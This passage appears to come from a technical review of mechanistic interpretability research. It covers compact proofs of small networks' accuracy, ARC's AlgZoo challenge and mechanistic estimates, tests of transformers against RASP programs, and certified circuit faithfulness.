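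The program can also simplify the attention scores, which form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. The rows are nearly identical, so the table is close to *rank one*, meaning that every row is nearly a multiple of a single row. The program can calculate the rank-one part exactly and bound the remainder, which avoids multiplying out the full table.

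The table gives average bounds over the 151 networks. The last column is explained below.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Simplified attention | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Simplified attention, cruder error limit | 2²² | 0.284 | 2¹² |
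| Simplified direct path | 2²¹ | 0.633 | 2¹³ |
| Simplified direct path, cruder error limit | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 | 2¹³ |

Simplifying the attention scores doesn't save any operations in networks this small. It would in larger ones, because the cost grows more slowly.

The averaging trick prevents the program from combining values that can't occur together. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts. When the largest number is 20, the first part is 100 and the second is within 1 of −100. When the largest number is 40, the first part is −100 and the second is within 1 of 100. The sum is never below −1, but a program that minimizes each part separately gets −100 − 101 = −201, because it combines the first part's value for 40 with the second part's value for 20. If the program first moves the second part's average for each largest number into the first part, it gets the correct minimum of −1.

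The bound in the last row corresponds to only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are presumably sequences that repeat one number four times, so the head has no other number to attend to.

The savings in computation are greater with longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than anyone could perform. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. Gross and colleagues estimated by sampling that the true accuracy is about 99.5%.

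### Measuring what the proof leaves unexplained

Gross and colleagues also wanted to measure how much understanding a proof uses. Their *unexplained dimensionality* counts the numbers that the proof has to take from the network without explaining them. Brute force treats the network as a table with 64 answer scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, which makes 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs only 12,800 numbers, or about 2¹⁴, in five tables that cover attention, copying, the direct path and two small effects of position.

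Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports the idea that they reflect more understanding. But they also gave weaker bounds, because every simplification discards some of what the network does. Comparing different kinds of proof could therefore suggest that understanding makes bounds worse.

Within a single kind of proof, however, the bound tended to be tighter when the explanation fit better. The rank-one description was more accurate in networks where the main pattern in the attention table was stronger relative to the next one. In the average network, it is about 620 times as strong. For one kind of proof, an increase of 100 in this ratio went with an increase of about two percentage points in tightness. The ratio explained 41% of the variation in tightness between networks, so other things affect the bound too.

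### Why small errors compound

Four matrices multiplied together produce the attention table. After removing their main patterns, the program has to bound the effect of what remains. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this remainder changes the difference between any two attention scores by less than 1.85. The scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the remainder is almost harmless.

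But finding the 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, the computationally heavy step that the proof is supposed to avoid. Methods that use less computation give much larger limits. The last column shows how many steps between neighbouring numbers each limit could cancel out.

| Method | Limit on the remainder | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Limit differences within rows, after some multiplication | 5.67 | 0.8 |
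| Combine the largest singular value (maximum stretching factor) of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Limit differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Combine the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 | 390 |

With a limit of 97, the proof can't rule out that the head attends more to 36 than to 50. The limit of 2,732 is useless because the numbers only run from 0 to 63. For this network, handling the attention matrices one at a time lowered the guaranteed accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

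The limits grow because the program has to allow for all the errors pointing in the same harmful direction. A sum of 32 numbers, each randomly 1 or −1, is typically about 6 in size, but the worst case is 32. Each further multiplication adds another gap between the typical case and the worst case. In the real network, most of the errors cancel, but Gross and colleagues found no way to prove this without a lot of computation. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't build up.

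Speaking to Filan, Jason Gross suggested two possible remedies. Researchers could train the network further to suppress noise that does nothing useful. Where the noise comes from parts that are useful elsewhere, they might rearrange the network more systematically, so that a program can put an upper bound on the overlap between the network's directions without comparing every pair. Both remedies make proofs easier by changing the network, so the resulting proof wouldn't apply to the original.

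### Rival explanations of the same networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, used this method to compare explanations that different researchers had published for the same kind of network. The networks learn the rule of a *group*, a set whose rule for combining any two elements into a third meets certain conditions. The main example is S₅, the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and there are 14,400 possible pairs.

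Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later argued that the neurons instead respond to *cosets*, blocks of related elements such as all the rearrangements that move object 1 to position 3.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both observations. The networks contain small sets of vectors, and the matrices only shuffle the vectors within each set. A typical set for S₅ has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. If a network followed this design exactly, the score of a proposed answer z for inputs x and y would depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the group's "do nothing" element exactly when z is right. A single run would then show how the network behaves on all 14,400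 pairs.

Real networks follow the design only approximately, so the bounding program builds an ideal network from the explanation and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others in it. The program then calculates an upper bound on how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones, and counts an input pair as correct only if the right answer's lead is larger than this bound.

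Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Brute force took an average of 2.20 seconds and proved 100% accuracy. The program based on sets of vectors took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average, while the one based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. The vector-based program saves little time here, but it would save more on larger groups, because its running time grows with the square of the group's size, while that of brute force grows with the cube.

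Although the bound averaged 50.4%, it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks didn't fit their explanation. Some were missing neurons for certain pairs of vectors. In others, a quantity that should have been the same for every pair varied. Excluding these networks left 55, with an average bound of 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7 is 50.4, the bounds for the 45 excluded networks must have averaged close to 0%.

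This is the best evidence so far that the bound measures something useful, because it exposed gaps that the researchers had not noticed in their own explanation. The evidence would be stronger if they had identified the unusual networks before seeing the bounds. Ten of the 55 networks also had bounds below 95%, with an average between 54% and 77%. Either the program set the bounds too low for these networks, or they differ from the explanation in some way that the inspection did not reveal.

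The explanation also accounts for an observation that wasn't used in the proof. S₅ has two main kinds of four-dimensional matrices, and the networks learn one of them much more often. According to Wu and colleagues, the more common kind needs only 25 neurons, while the other needs 100.

All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined have the coset structure, and it follows from their own explanation, so the 0% for cosets doesn't mean that the coset observations are false. The observations specify that a neuron responds in the same way throughout a coset, but not what that response is or how the output weights use it. Because the program assumed the worst about everything left open, it could guarantee nothing.

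Stander and colleagues supported their explanation by intervening on the networks. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that could not work by cosets and got results in the same direction. In this case, the interventions were an easier test to pass than the proof.

### Opening up the MLP

The networks that find a maximum have no MLP, and much of the difficulty in larger transformers comes from MLPs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) addresses this difficulty in networks that add two numbers and wrap around at 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Researchers had already described the MLP's inputs and outputs as waves and knew that the MLP doubles their frequency, but they had established this by testing every input, which doesn't explain how the MLP does it.

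Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the integral is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron handles one angle φ and contributes the area of one thin rectangle, and the rectangles together approximate the area under the curve.

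The explanation leads directly to an error limit. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, so the area of a rectangle of width w, centred on its neuron's angle, differs from the area under the curve by at most w²/2. Adding up these limits, with a correction for rectangles that aren't centred, limits the total error for every a, b and c at once. The computation required depends on the number of neurons, not the number of inputs. Yip and colleagues apply this to the part of the ReLU that isn't linear, since the linear part is easy to calculate exactly.

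In their main network, the actual errors are 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, while the guaranteed limits are 48% to 70%. The limits are informative because they are below 100%, but they are more than ten times the actual errors. The rectangles are unevenly placed, and a surplus of them in one area partly cancels a shortage in the next. Yip and colleagues know that the errors cancel, but as with the attention matrices, they can't calculate the effect with little computation.

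They trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and output. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total. For 82% of those frequencies, the actual errors were small, and the guaranteed limit was typically about half what a naive method would give.

These limits apply to one step of the calculation and do not directly measure the network's accuracy. The integral is also only part of the explanation. The wave formula it implies fits the network's answer scores less well than a simpler formula from earlier work (R² of 0.86 against 0.98). Yip and colleagues traced the difference to weaker waves at twice the main frequency, which help when the main calculation gives the right answer only a small lead. The error limits cover only the main frequencies, so they could not have revealed this omission.

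### Generating proofs automatically

In all three studies, people had to devise a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) presents a general procedure based on a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one shared list of features to reconstruct a network's activations at many layers. If the reconstruction were perfect, a program could read the answer from the features and skip the layers in between. To get a proof, the program has to limit the reconstruction error layer by layer:

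error after the layer ≤ K × (error before the layer) + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. This formula has the same compounding problem. If K were 3 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.001 could grow to 59.

Some of the new error comes from features that interact inside a neuron. If one feature contributes 5 and another −3, the neuron outputs ReLU(2) = 2, but treating the features separately gives ReLU(5) + ReLU(−3) = 5. The procedure therefore keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error.

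In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature accounted for an average of only 30% of the total size of the features' contributions to a neuron. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The procedure can give informative bounds within a single MLP layer, but its bounds for the whole model are still useless. For now, it is more useful for measuring how features interact than for guaranteeing what a model does.

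Researchers disagree about whether the approach can ever work for large models. Jason Gross told Filan in 2025 that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle. The Alignment Research Center funded the work on finding a maximum, but its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long term. The center now works on mathematical estimates that do not require a full proof.

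### What a good or bad bound shows

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use criteria from the philosophy of science to compare compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis. They rate compact proofs highly, partly because the method rewards accuracy and simplicity together. (Jaburi also worked on the study of group networks.) But the score also depends on how well someone translates the explanation into a proof.

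The experiments on finding a maximum show how large this effect can be. The averaging trick raised the sub-cubic bound from 35% to 70% with about the same computation and no new discovery about the networks. With the simplified direct path, a better way of limiting errors raised the bound from almost zero to 63%. A researcher who had only the cruder proof might have concluded that a good explanation was worthless. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but they don't treat a poor bound as strong evidence against it.

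In small networks, researchers can often find out why a bound is poor by comparing it with the actual error. Yip and colleagues did this for their MLP and found that the actual errors were small, so most of the looseness came from the proof. If the actual error is large, the network doesn't closely follow the explanation, and a cleverer proof won't help.

Comparisons between rival explanations can also be unfair, because one proof may have received more effort than the other. Wu and colleagues wrote the bounding programs for both their own explanation and the coset explanation, and they acknowledge that some of the worst-case assumptions in the coset program may have been unnecessarily strong. The comparison would be fairer if each explanation's supporters wrote its program, or if an automated system had the same budget to search for a proof from each explanation.

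A tight bound also supports only the claims that the proof uses. The cubic proof guarantees 95% accuracy for the networks that find a maximum, but it never uses the claim that larger numbers get more attention. It looks up the attention scores in a table and would work just as well if the scores followed a more complicated pattern that still gave the right answers. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that most of their proofs contain little about what the network is doing. A researcher could find out which parts of an explanation a bound supports by replacing each claim in turn with a worst-case assumption and seeing how far the bound falls.

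## How completely have small trained networks been explained?

A proof can guarantee that a network is accurate while leaving most of the network unexplained. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks, and invited other researchers to pursue the harder goal of explaining them completely. The collection contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple tasks. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it still doesn't understand one with 432 parameters after a lot of work.

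### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC judges an explanation by the *mechanistic estimate* it leads to. This is a number, such as the network's accuracy, that someone deduces from the network's structure instead of measuring by running the network on examples. It can be very crude. If a network chooses between ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, even if nobody has looked at the weights.

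A compact proof must allow for the worst case in any errors it leaves unexplained, but an estimate can treat those errors as random noise unless the weights give some reason not to. The drawback is that the estimate is not guaranteed to be correct.

ARC therefore needs a way to tell good estimates from bad ones, and it mostly compares them with random sampling. If a network's true accuracy is 95.3%, running it on 1,000 random inputs gives an estimate that is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points, and reducing the error to 0.07 points takes 100,000 inputs. A mechanistic estimate is competitive if its average squared error is as small as that of sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that a competitive method always exists, provided that it receives suitable advice about the network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes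 this goal as more concrete than ARC's earlier ones and closer to useful applications.

*Surprise accounting* is a stricter test. It measures in bits how surprising the network's performance is, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The total includes the surprising facts that the explanation relies on and whatever the explanation leaves surprising about the performance. Training can also be measured in bits, because it selects one unusually good set of weights from a huge number of possible ones. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select its weights.

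### Ten parameters

The networks ARC has studied longest take a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. The smallest network in ARC's case study takes only two numbers, a and b, so the correct output is the position of the smaller number. It has two hidden neurons and ten weights.

ARC's analysis divides the possible inputs into regions where the network is linear, and a slightly shortened version goes as follows. After rescaling the neurons, which doesn't change what the network computes, we can write their final values as

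h₁ = ReLU(b − r·a)

h₂ = ReLU(s·a − b)

where r and s are positive weights. The network uses one pair of values for r and s when a is positive and another pair when a is negative. In both cases, the sizes of the trained weights ensure that r·a ≤ a ≤ s·a. The network answers "second position" if v·h₂ is greater than u·h₁, where u and v are positive numbers that come from the output weights. Otherwise, it answers "first position".

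| Value of b | Active neurons | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below r·a | h₂ only | Second position, which is right because b < a |
| Between r·a and s·a | Both | Depends on the exact weights |
| Above s·a | h₁ only | First position, which is right because a < b |

Each sign of a has three cases, which gives six linear regions. The network can make mistakes only in the two middle regions, where it compares (ur + vs)·a with (u + v)·b. It would always be right if the two coefficients were equal, but in the trained network they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. So when a is 1, the network can give the wrong answer only if b is within about 0.0005 of 1.

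This also predicts how often the network fails. The inputs a and b come from a normal distribution, so the point (a, b) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The wrong answers fill two thin wedges along the line a = b, with a combined angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, so the predicted error rate is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. ARC found that the measured rate was very close. Estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

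ARC then counted the surprising facts in its explanation:

- The signs of the ten weights account for 10 bits.
- Whether each of four hidden weights is larger or smaller than 1 accounts for 4 bits.
- Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions accounts for 4 bits.
- The near-equality of the coefficients accounts for 11 bits in each of the two middle regions, or 22 in total.

This adds up to about 40 bits. The 4 bits for the outer regions seem unnecessary, because the ratio of the coefficients there is always r or s, and ARC had already checked the sizes of those weights. With or without them, the total is plausibly close to the amount of optimization in training, since training probably had to make the middle coefficients nearly equal. But ARC did not measure that amount, so its claim of full understanding depends partly on judgement.

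ARC also used the explanation to build a better network by hand. Setting r and s to 1 gives h₁ = ReLU(b − a) and h₂ = ReLU(a − b), the same pair of neurons as in networks P and Q. With equal output weights, this network is always right.

### From 32 to 432 parameters

Checking every region is reasonable when there are six, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with sequence length. An explanation that needs a separate fact for each region then soon contains more surprise than the weights can hold.

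The 32-parameter network has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries, where different parts of the network behave almost identically. This gave two estimates of the accuracy, one of which takes more computation. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling, but ARC is less sure that they amount to a full understanding. A version that ARC built by hand reaches 99.99% accuracy.

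The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Its neurons make 160 on/off decisions per sequence, so checking every pattern is hopeless. ARC instead looked for neurons with a recognizable job. Neurons 2 and 4 depend almost entirely on each other and on the latest number, x:

new neuron 2 ≈ ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

new neuron 4 ≈ ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

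Together, they track the largest number so far, starting from zero. Neuron 7 subtracts x from their previous sum, which gives the distance between the latest number and the largest. The table shows idealized values for the sequence 3, 1, 5, 2.

| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum of neurons 2 and 4 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
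| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Neurons 6 and 1 each compute the largest number so far with one recent number left out, then subtract the latest number. Neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that. These *leave-one-out maxima* are useful for the task because leaving 5 out of the sequence above lowers the maximum to 3, the second-largest number, while leaving out any other number doesn't change it.

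ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. But it has 22 hidden neurons and the trained network has only 16, so it can't be an exact description of how the trained one works. ARC has explained five of the trained network's neurons, and most of the other 11 have dense connections that are harder to interpret. The five explanations are approximate, and ARC has not worked out how their errors affect the final answer, so it can't use them to calculate the network's accuracy.

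ARC's challenge is to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights many times and averaging the estimates' squared error over the altered networks.

### Progress since January 2026

Two readers who took up the challenge have described more of the network. One found that the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely fits (R² = 0.992) a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The other found that the network gets every answer right if all but the two largest numbers are set to zero, so its mistakes seem to come from interference by the smaller numbers. This reader also found that disabling almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy, so the 11 unexplained neurons are unlikely to be mostly idle.

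Both accounts rely partly on patterns that the readers observed by running the network. A mechanistic estimate would have to derive those patterns from the weights. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have met the challenge.

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method that estimates the average output of a network with random weights without running it. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers. For example, if a neuron's input is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, its average output after the ReLU can be calculated without sampling as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets. In some cases, they reached the same accuracy with less than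 a hundredth of the arithmetic, although they often took longer to run because ARC had not optimized the code.

This success doesn't carry over directly to the 432-parameter network. The method assumes that activations are close to normally distributed and corrects for the simplest departures from that assumption. Training can make much more specific departures important, and the method would need to be given information about which ones to track. ARC has reported some progress on trained two-layer MLPs, but its public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd used only random networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives the contest deadline as 17 October 2026. AIcrowd describes estimates for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

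In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the center's executive director describes two bets behind this work. The first is that every behaviour of a network has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which the director considers less likely than not. The 432-parameter network is a small piece of evidence against the second bet, because it was easy to train but has been hard to explain.

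### Testing a network for a program that theory prescribes

ARC started from the weights and looked for a mechanism. Researchers can also start with a program that should solve the task and test whether a trained network follows it. This makes much larger networks manageable, because researchers only have to check the program's variables and can leave the rest of the network unexplained.

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, did this for adding 1 to a binary number. Their program is in B-RASP, a version of RASP in which every value is true or false. It calculates three variables for each bit:

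- The retrieved bit is a copy of the input bit at the same position.
- The carry is 1 if all the lower bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. For the last bit, which has no lower bits, it is always 1.
- The output bit is 1 if exactly one of the other two variables is 1.

For example, adding 1 to 1011 gives 1100:

| Position | Retrieved bit | Lower bits | Carry | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 011 | 0 | 1 |
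| 2 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | none | 1 | 0 |

A theorem about which languages B-RASP and transformers can recognize covers only transformers with *hard attention*, where each head copies from the single position with the highest score. It does not extend to softmax attention, which can only approximate hard attention, and it does not establish which of the possible solutions training will find. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a trained transformer uses this program.

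Lu and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and about 404,000 parameters on numbers of 8 to 24 bits. The networks got every test example right. To look for the three variables, the researchers used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), a form of interchange intervention. An ordinary interchange intervention copies whole neurons or components, but a network may store a variable as a direction that cuts across many neurons. DAS uses gradient descent to find that direction. If h_base and h_source are the activations on two inputs and d is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

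h_new = h_base + (d·h_source − d·h_base) × d

The swap replaces the part of the base activation that lies along d with the matching part of the source activation and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if h_base = (2, 1), h_source = (0, 3) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the base has a value of 2.0 along d and the source has 2.4, so the new activation is (2, 1) + 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.24, 1.32). Training adjusts d so that the network's output after such swaps matches the program's prediction as often as possible. The researchers then score the direction on new pairs of inputs.

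The table gives the scores for 16-bit numbers, with chance at 0.5. The last four rows are controls, which test each variable at the place where it originally scored best.

| Test | Retrieved bit | Carry | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 attention | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| After layer 1 MLP | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| After layer 2 attention | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| After layer 2 MLP | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
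| Wrong program: output is "bit and carry" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Wrong program: output is "bit or carry" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Right program, untrained network | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Right program, network trained to subtract 1 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Each variable scores highest where the program suggests it should, which is after attention for the retrieved bit and after MLPs for the other two. The variables also appeared in a sensible order during training, with the retrieved bit first, then the carry and then the output. Simpler methods did worse. A linear classifier could read each variable from the activations with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping values along its direction scored only 0.68 to 0.82, so activations can contain information in a form that the network doesn't use.

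The output bit's score of 0.97 is weak evidence about the mechanism. After the last MLP, the network only has to read off its answer, so any network that gives right answers should have a direction that passes this test. The two wrong programs are also weak controls, because they change only the output rule and keep the same definitions of the retrieved bit and the carry. The network trained to subtract is a better control for the carry, since subtraction depends on whether all the lower bits are 0, not whether they are all 1. DAS searches for the direction that scores best, so the case for the carry depends heavily on this control.

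The control's results are hard to reconcile with the arithmetic of the task, though. For a random 16-bit number, adding 1 and subtracting 1 give the same bit at about seven positions in eight, because carries rarely travel far. A network trained to subtract should therefore agree with the addition program's output on most swaps, but its reported score is 0.52. Lu and colleagues also describe sampling pairs of inputs with different carries and averaging over every position, but the carry at the last position is always 1, so no such pair exists there. They may have used a more balanced sample than this description suggests. Until someone clarifies this, the pattern in the table is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

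Even at face value, a score of 0.96 means that about one swap in 25 contradicts the program. The program is therefore not an exact account of the mechanism, although the network answers every test example correctly. The program also omits a step, because none of the three variables describes how an attention head brings the MLP information about the lower bits. The MLP needs this information to calculate the carry, and it has direct access only to its own position.

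### Turning trained transformers into programs

Lu and colleagues needed to know the program in advance. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts a program from the weights of an ordinarily trained transformer, roughly the reverse of what Tracr does. The paper's language, D-RASP, uses softmax, so it avoids the gap between hard attention and real transformers.

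Huang and colleagues begin by translating the whole network into D-RASP. Information in a transformer can take many routes, for example from a token through a head in layer 1 and then one in layer 3. D-RASP gives each route its own variable. Most of these variables have one entry per token or per position, which makes them easier to read than raw activations. Huang and colleagues prove that the translation is exact if normalization multiplies the activations by a fixed factor instead of one that changes with the input. They therefore replace each normalization step with a fixed version and check whether the network still behaves the same.

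The translated program is usually far too long to read. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a network with one layer and four heads became 56 lines, while one with four layers of four heads became 16,201,616. The next step is to remove everything unimportant:

1. Learn which parts of the program can go without changing the output much, as subnetwork probing does for a network's components. The method starts with large groups of lines, so it never has to write out the full program.
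2. Try to replace each remaining MLP with a simple operation from a fixed library, such as "keep only the largest entry".
3. Try to replace the tables of numbers that control attention and output with simple rules, such as "attend to the previous position".

Both versions of the most-frequent-character network were reduced to a three-line program. The program averages the tokens seen so far to get each character's share, then uses those shares directly as scores. On "abac", the shares are 1/2 for a and 1/4 each for b and c, so the answer is a.

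Another program checks brackets that can be nested up to four deep. Averaging gives shares instead of counts, but the text begins with a marker that appears exactly once, so the marker's share equals the share of a single bracket. The program allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by less than four times the marker's share.

Huang and colleagues count a program as a success if it matches the network's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of random inputs. They trained networks on sequences of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 150. The method's success was closely related to whether a network still worked on the longer sequences.

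| Type of task | Worked on longer sequences | Of these, successfully turned into programs | Failed on longer sequences | Of these, successfully turned into programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues expected this pattern, because earlier work suggests that transformers handle longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for the task. They conclude from the failures that some networks rely on tangled shortcuts that no short program can capture. In support of this view, they could not turn some of those networks into programs even when they used only sequences of the lengths seen in training.

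When the method fails to find a short program, the network may not have one, or the method may have missed it. The most interesting failures are on the five formal languages where the network still worked on longer inputs. For brackets nested three deep, the method failed because the network didn't work with fixed normalization, but the method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. It would be odd if the depth-three network worked completely differently from the others. Running the method on compiled networks, which certainly have a short program, would give a better idea of how often it misses one.

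The 90% threshold is also much looser than ARC's standard. A program can match a network on 90% of inputs and still explain little about the other 10%, which may include most of the network's mistakes. For the 432-parameter network, a program that always gave the right answer would match the network 95.3% of the time, so it would pass the threshold without explaining any of the network's errors.

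## Can a verifier certify that a claimed circuit is faithful?

Most tests of a circuit use a finite sample of inputs. But faithfulness, meaning that the circuit's output stays close to the network's, is a claim about outputs, so in a small network a verifier can check it over a whole region of inputs. Hadad and colleagues built an automatic circuit search based on such proofs. The search uses two guarantees, one for changes to the input and one for changes to the values that replace the rest of the network.

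### Agreement over a region of inputs

Let f_G(z) be the full network's output on input z. Let f_C(z | α) be the output when only circuit C computes and every part outside it keeps a fixed value from the list α. The circuit is *input-robust* over a region Z, with tolerance δ, if

|f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

This means that the circuit's output differs from the network's by at most δ throughout the region. In the experiments, Z consists of small boxes around real images, in which every pixel can change by up to ε. The experiments also set all the values in α to zero.

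The clipping network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) shows why a region is a harder test than a single input. Suppose the claimed circuit is the first neuron alone, with the second set to zero, so that it outputs ReLU(x). At x = 0.9, the circuit and the network both output 0.9. But if x can vary by 0.3 in either direction, it can reach 1.2, where the circuit outputs 1.2 and the network outputs 1. This gap of 0.2 is the largest in the region, so the circuit is input-robust with δ = 0.2 but not with δ = 0.1.

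The verifier checks this on the stacked network from the first section, which gives the circuit and the full network the same input.

### Agreement over replacement values

Since the choice of replacement values can change which circuit looks better, the second guarantee covers a whole range of them. Let H(Z) be the set of all combinations of values that the parts outside C take when the full network runs on inputs from Z. The circuit is *patching-robust* for an input x if

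|f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every α in H(Z)

Here, the circuit always runs on x, while a second input z ranges over the region and supplies the replacement values. In the clipping network, let x = 0.9 and let z range from 0.6 to 1.2. The second neuron then takes values from 0 to 0.2, so the circuit's output ranges from 0.9 down to 0.7. The largest gap is again 0.2.

This guarantee becomes very weak when the region is small. If Z contains only x, the replacement values are the network's original ones, so every circuit passes, even an empty one. The results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fit this, with the average certified circuit containing 11.3 of the network's 34 neurons at ε = 0.005 and 23.2 at ε = 0.05. In a later experiment that combined both guarantees, one run returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded. Patching robustness therefore shows that ordinary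 variation in the rest of the network hardly affects the output near x, but not that the circuit could work without the rest.

### Certified circuits and sampled circuits

The search starts with the full network and tries to remove one part at a time, working back from the later layers. It keeps a removal only if the remaining circuit passes a test. In the sampling version, the test compares the circuit with the network on three images of the same class. In the certified version, the verifier must prove that the two agree on every input in the boxes around those images.

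Hadad and colleagues ran both versions on four image-processing networks. Three were for MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The fourth, TaxiNet, estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from a picture of the runway. Each part is a neuron in the MNIST network and a filter in the others. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image. Each search produced a circuit for one batch of three images, with at least 100 batches per network. After each search, the verifier checked whether the sampled circuit also held over the region.

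| Network | Parts | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Size of certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits held in 100% of cases, but the search guarantees this by rejecting any removal that the verifier can't prove safe. The sampled circuits' failure rate is more informative, and so is the increase in circuit size from certification, which was only 2% to 26%. On MNIST, the average certified circuit had about four neurons that the sampled one lacked and was missing about one that the sampled one had.

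The sampling version was a weak baseline, however, because it tested only the three unaltered images. The search therefore did not favour circuits that also worked on nearby images. A stronger version would run an attack program on the altered images and reject a removal whenever the attack found a large gap. This would probably take much less time than certification and might produce circuits that are usually faithful. Comparing it with certification would show how much the proof adds.

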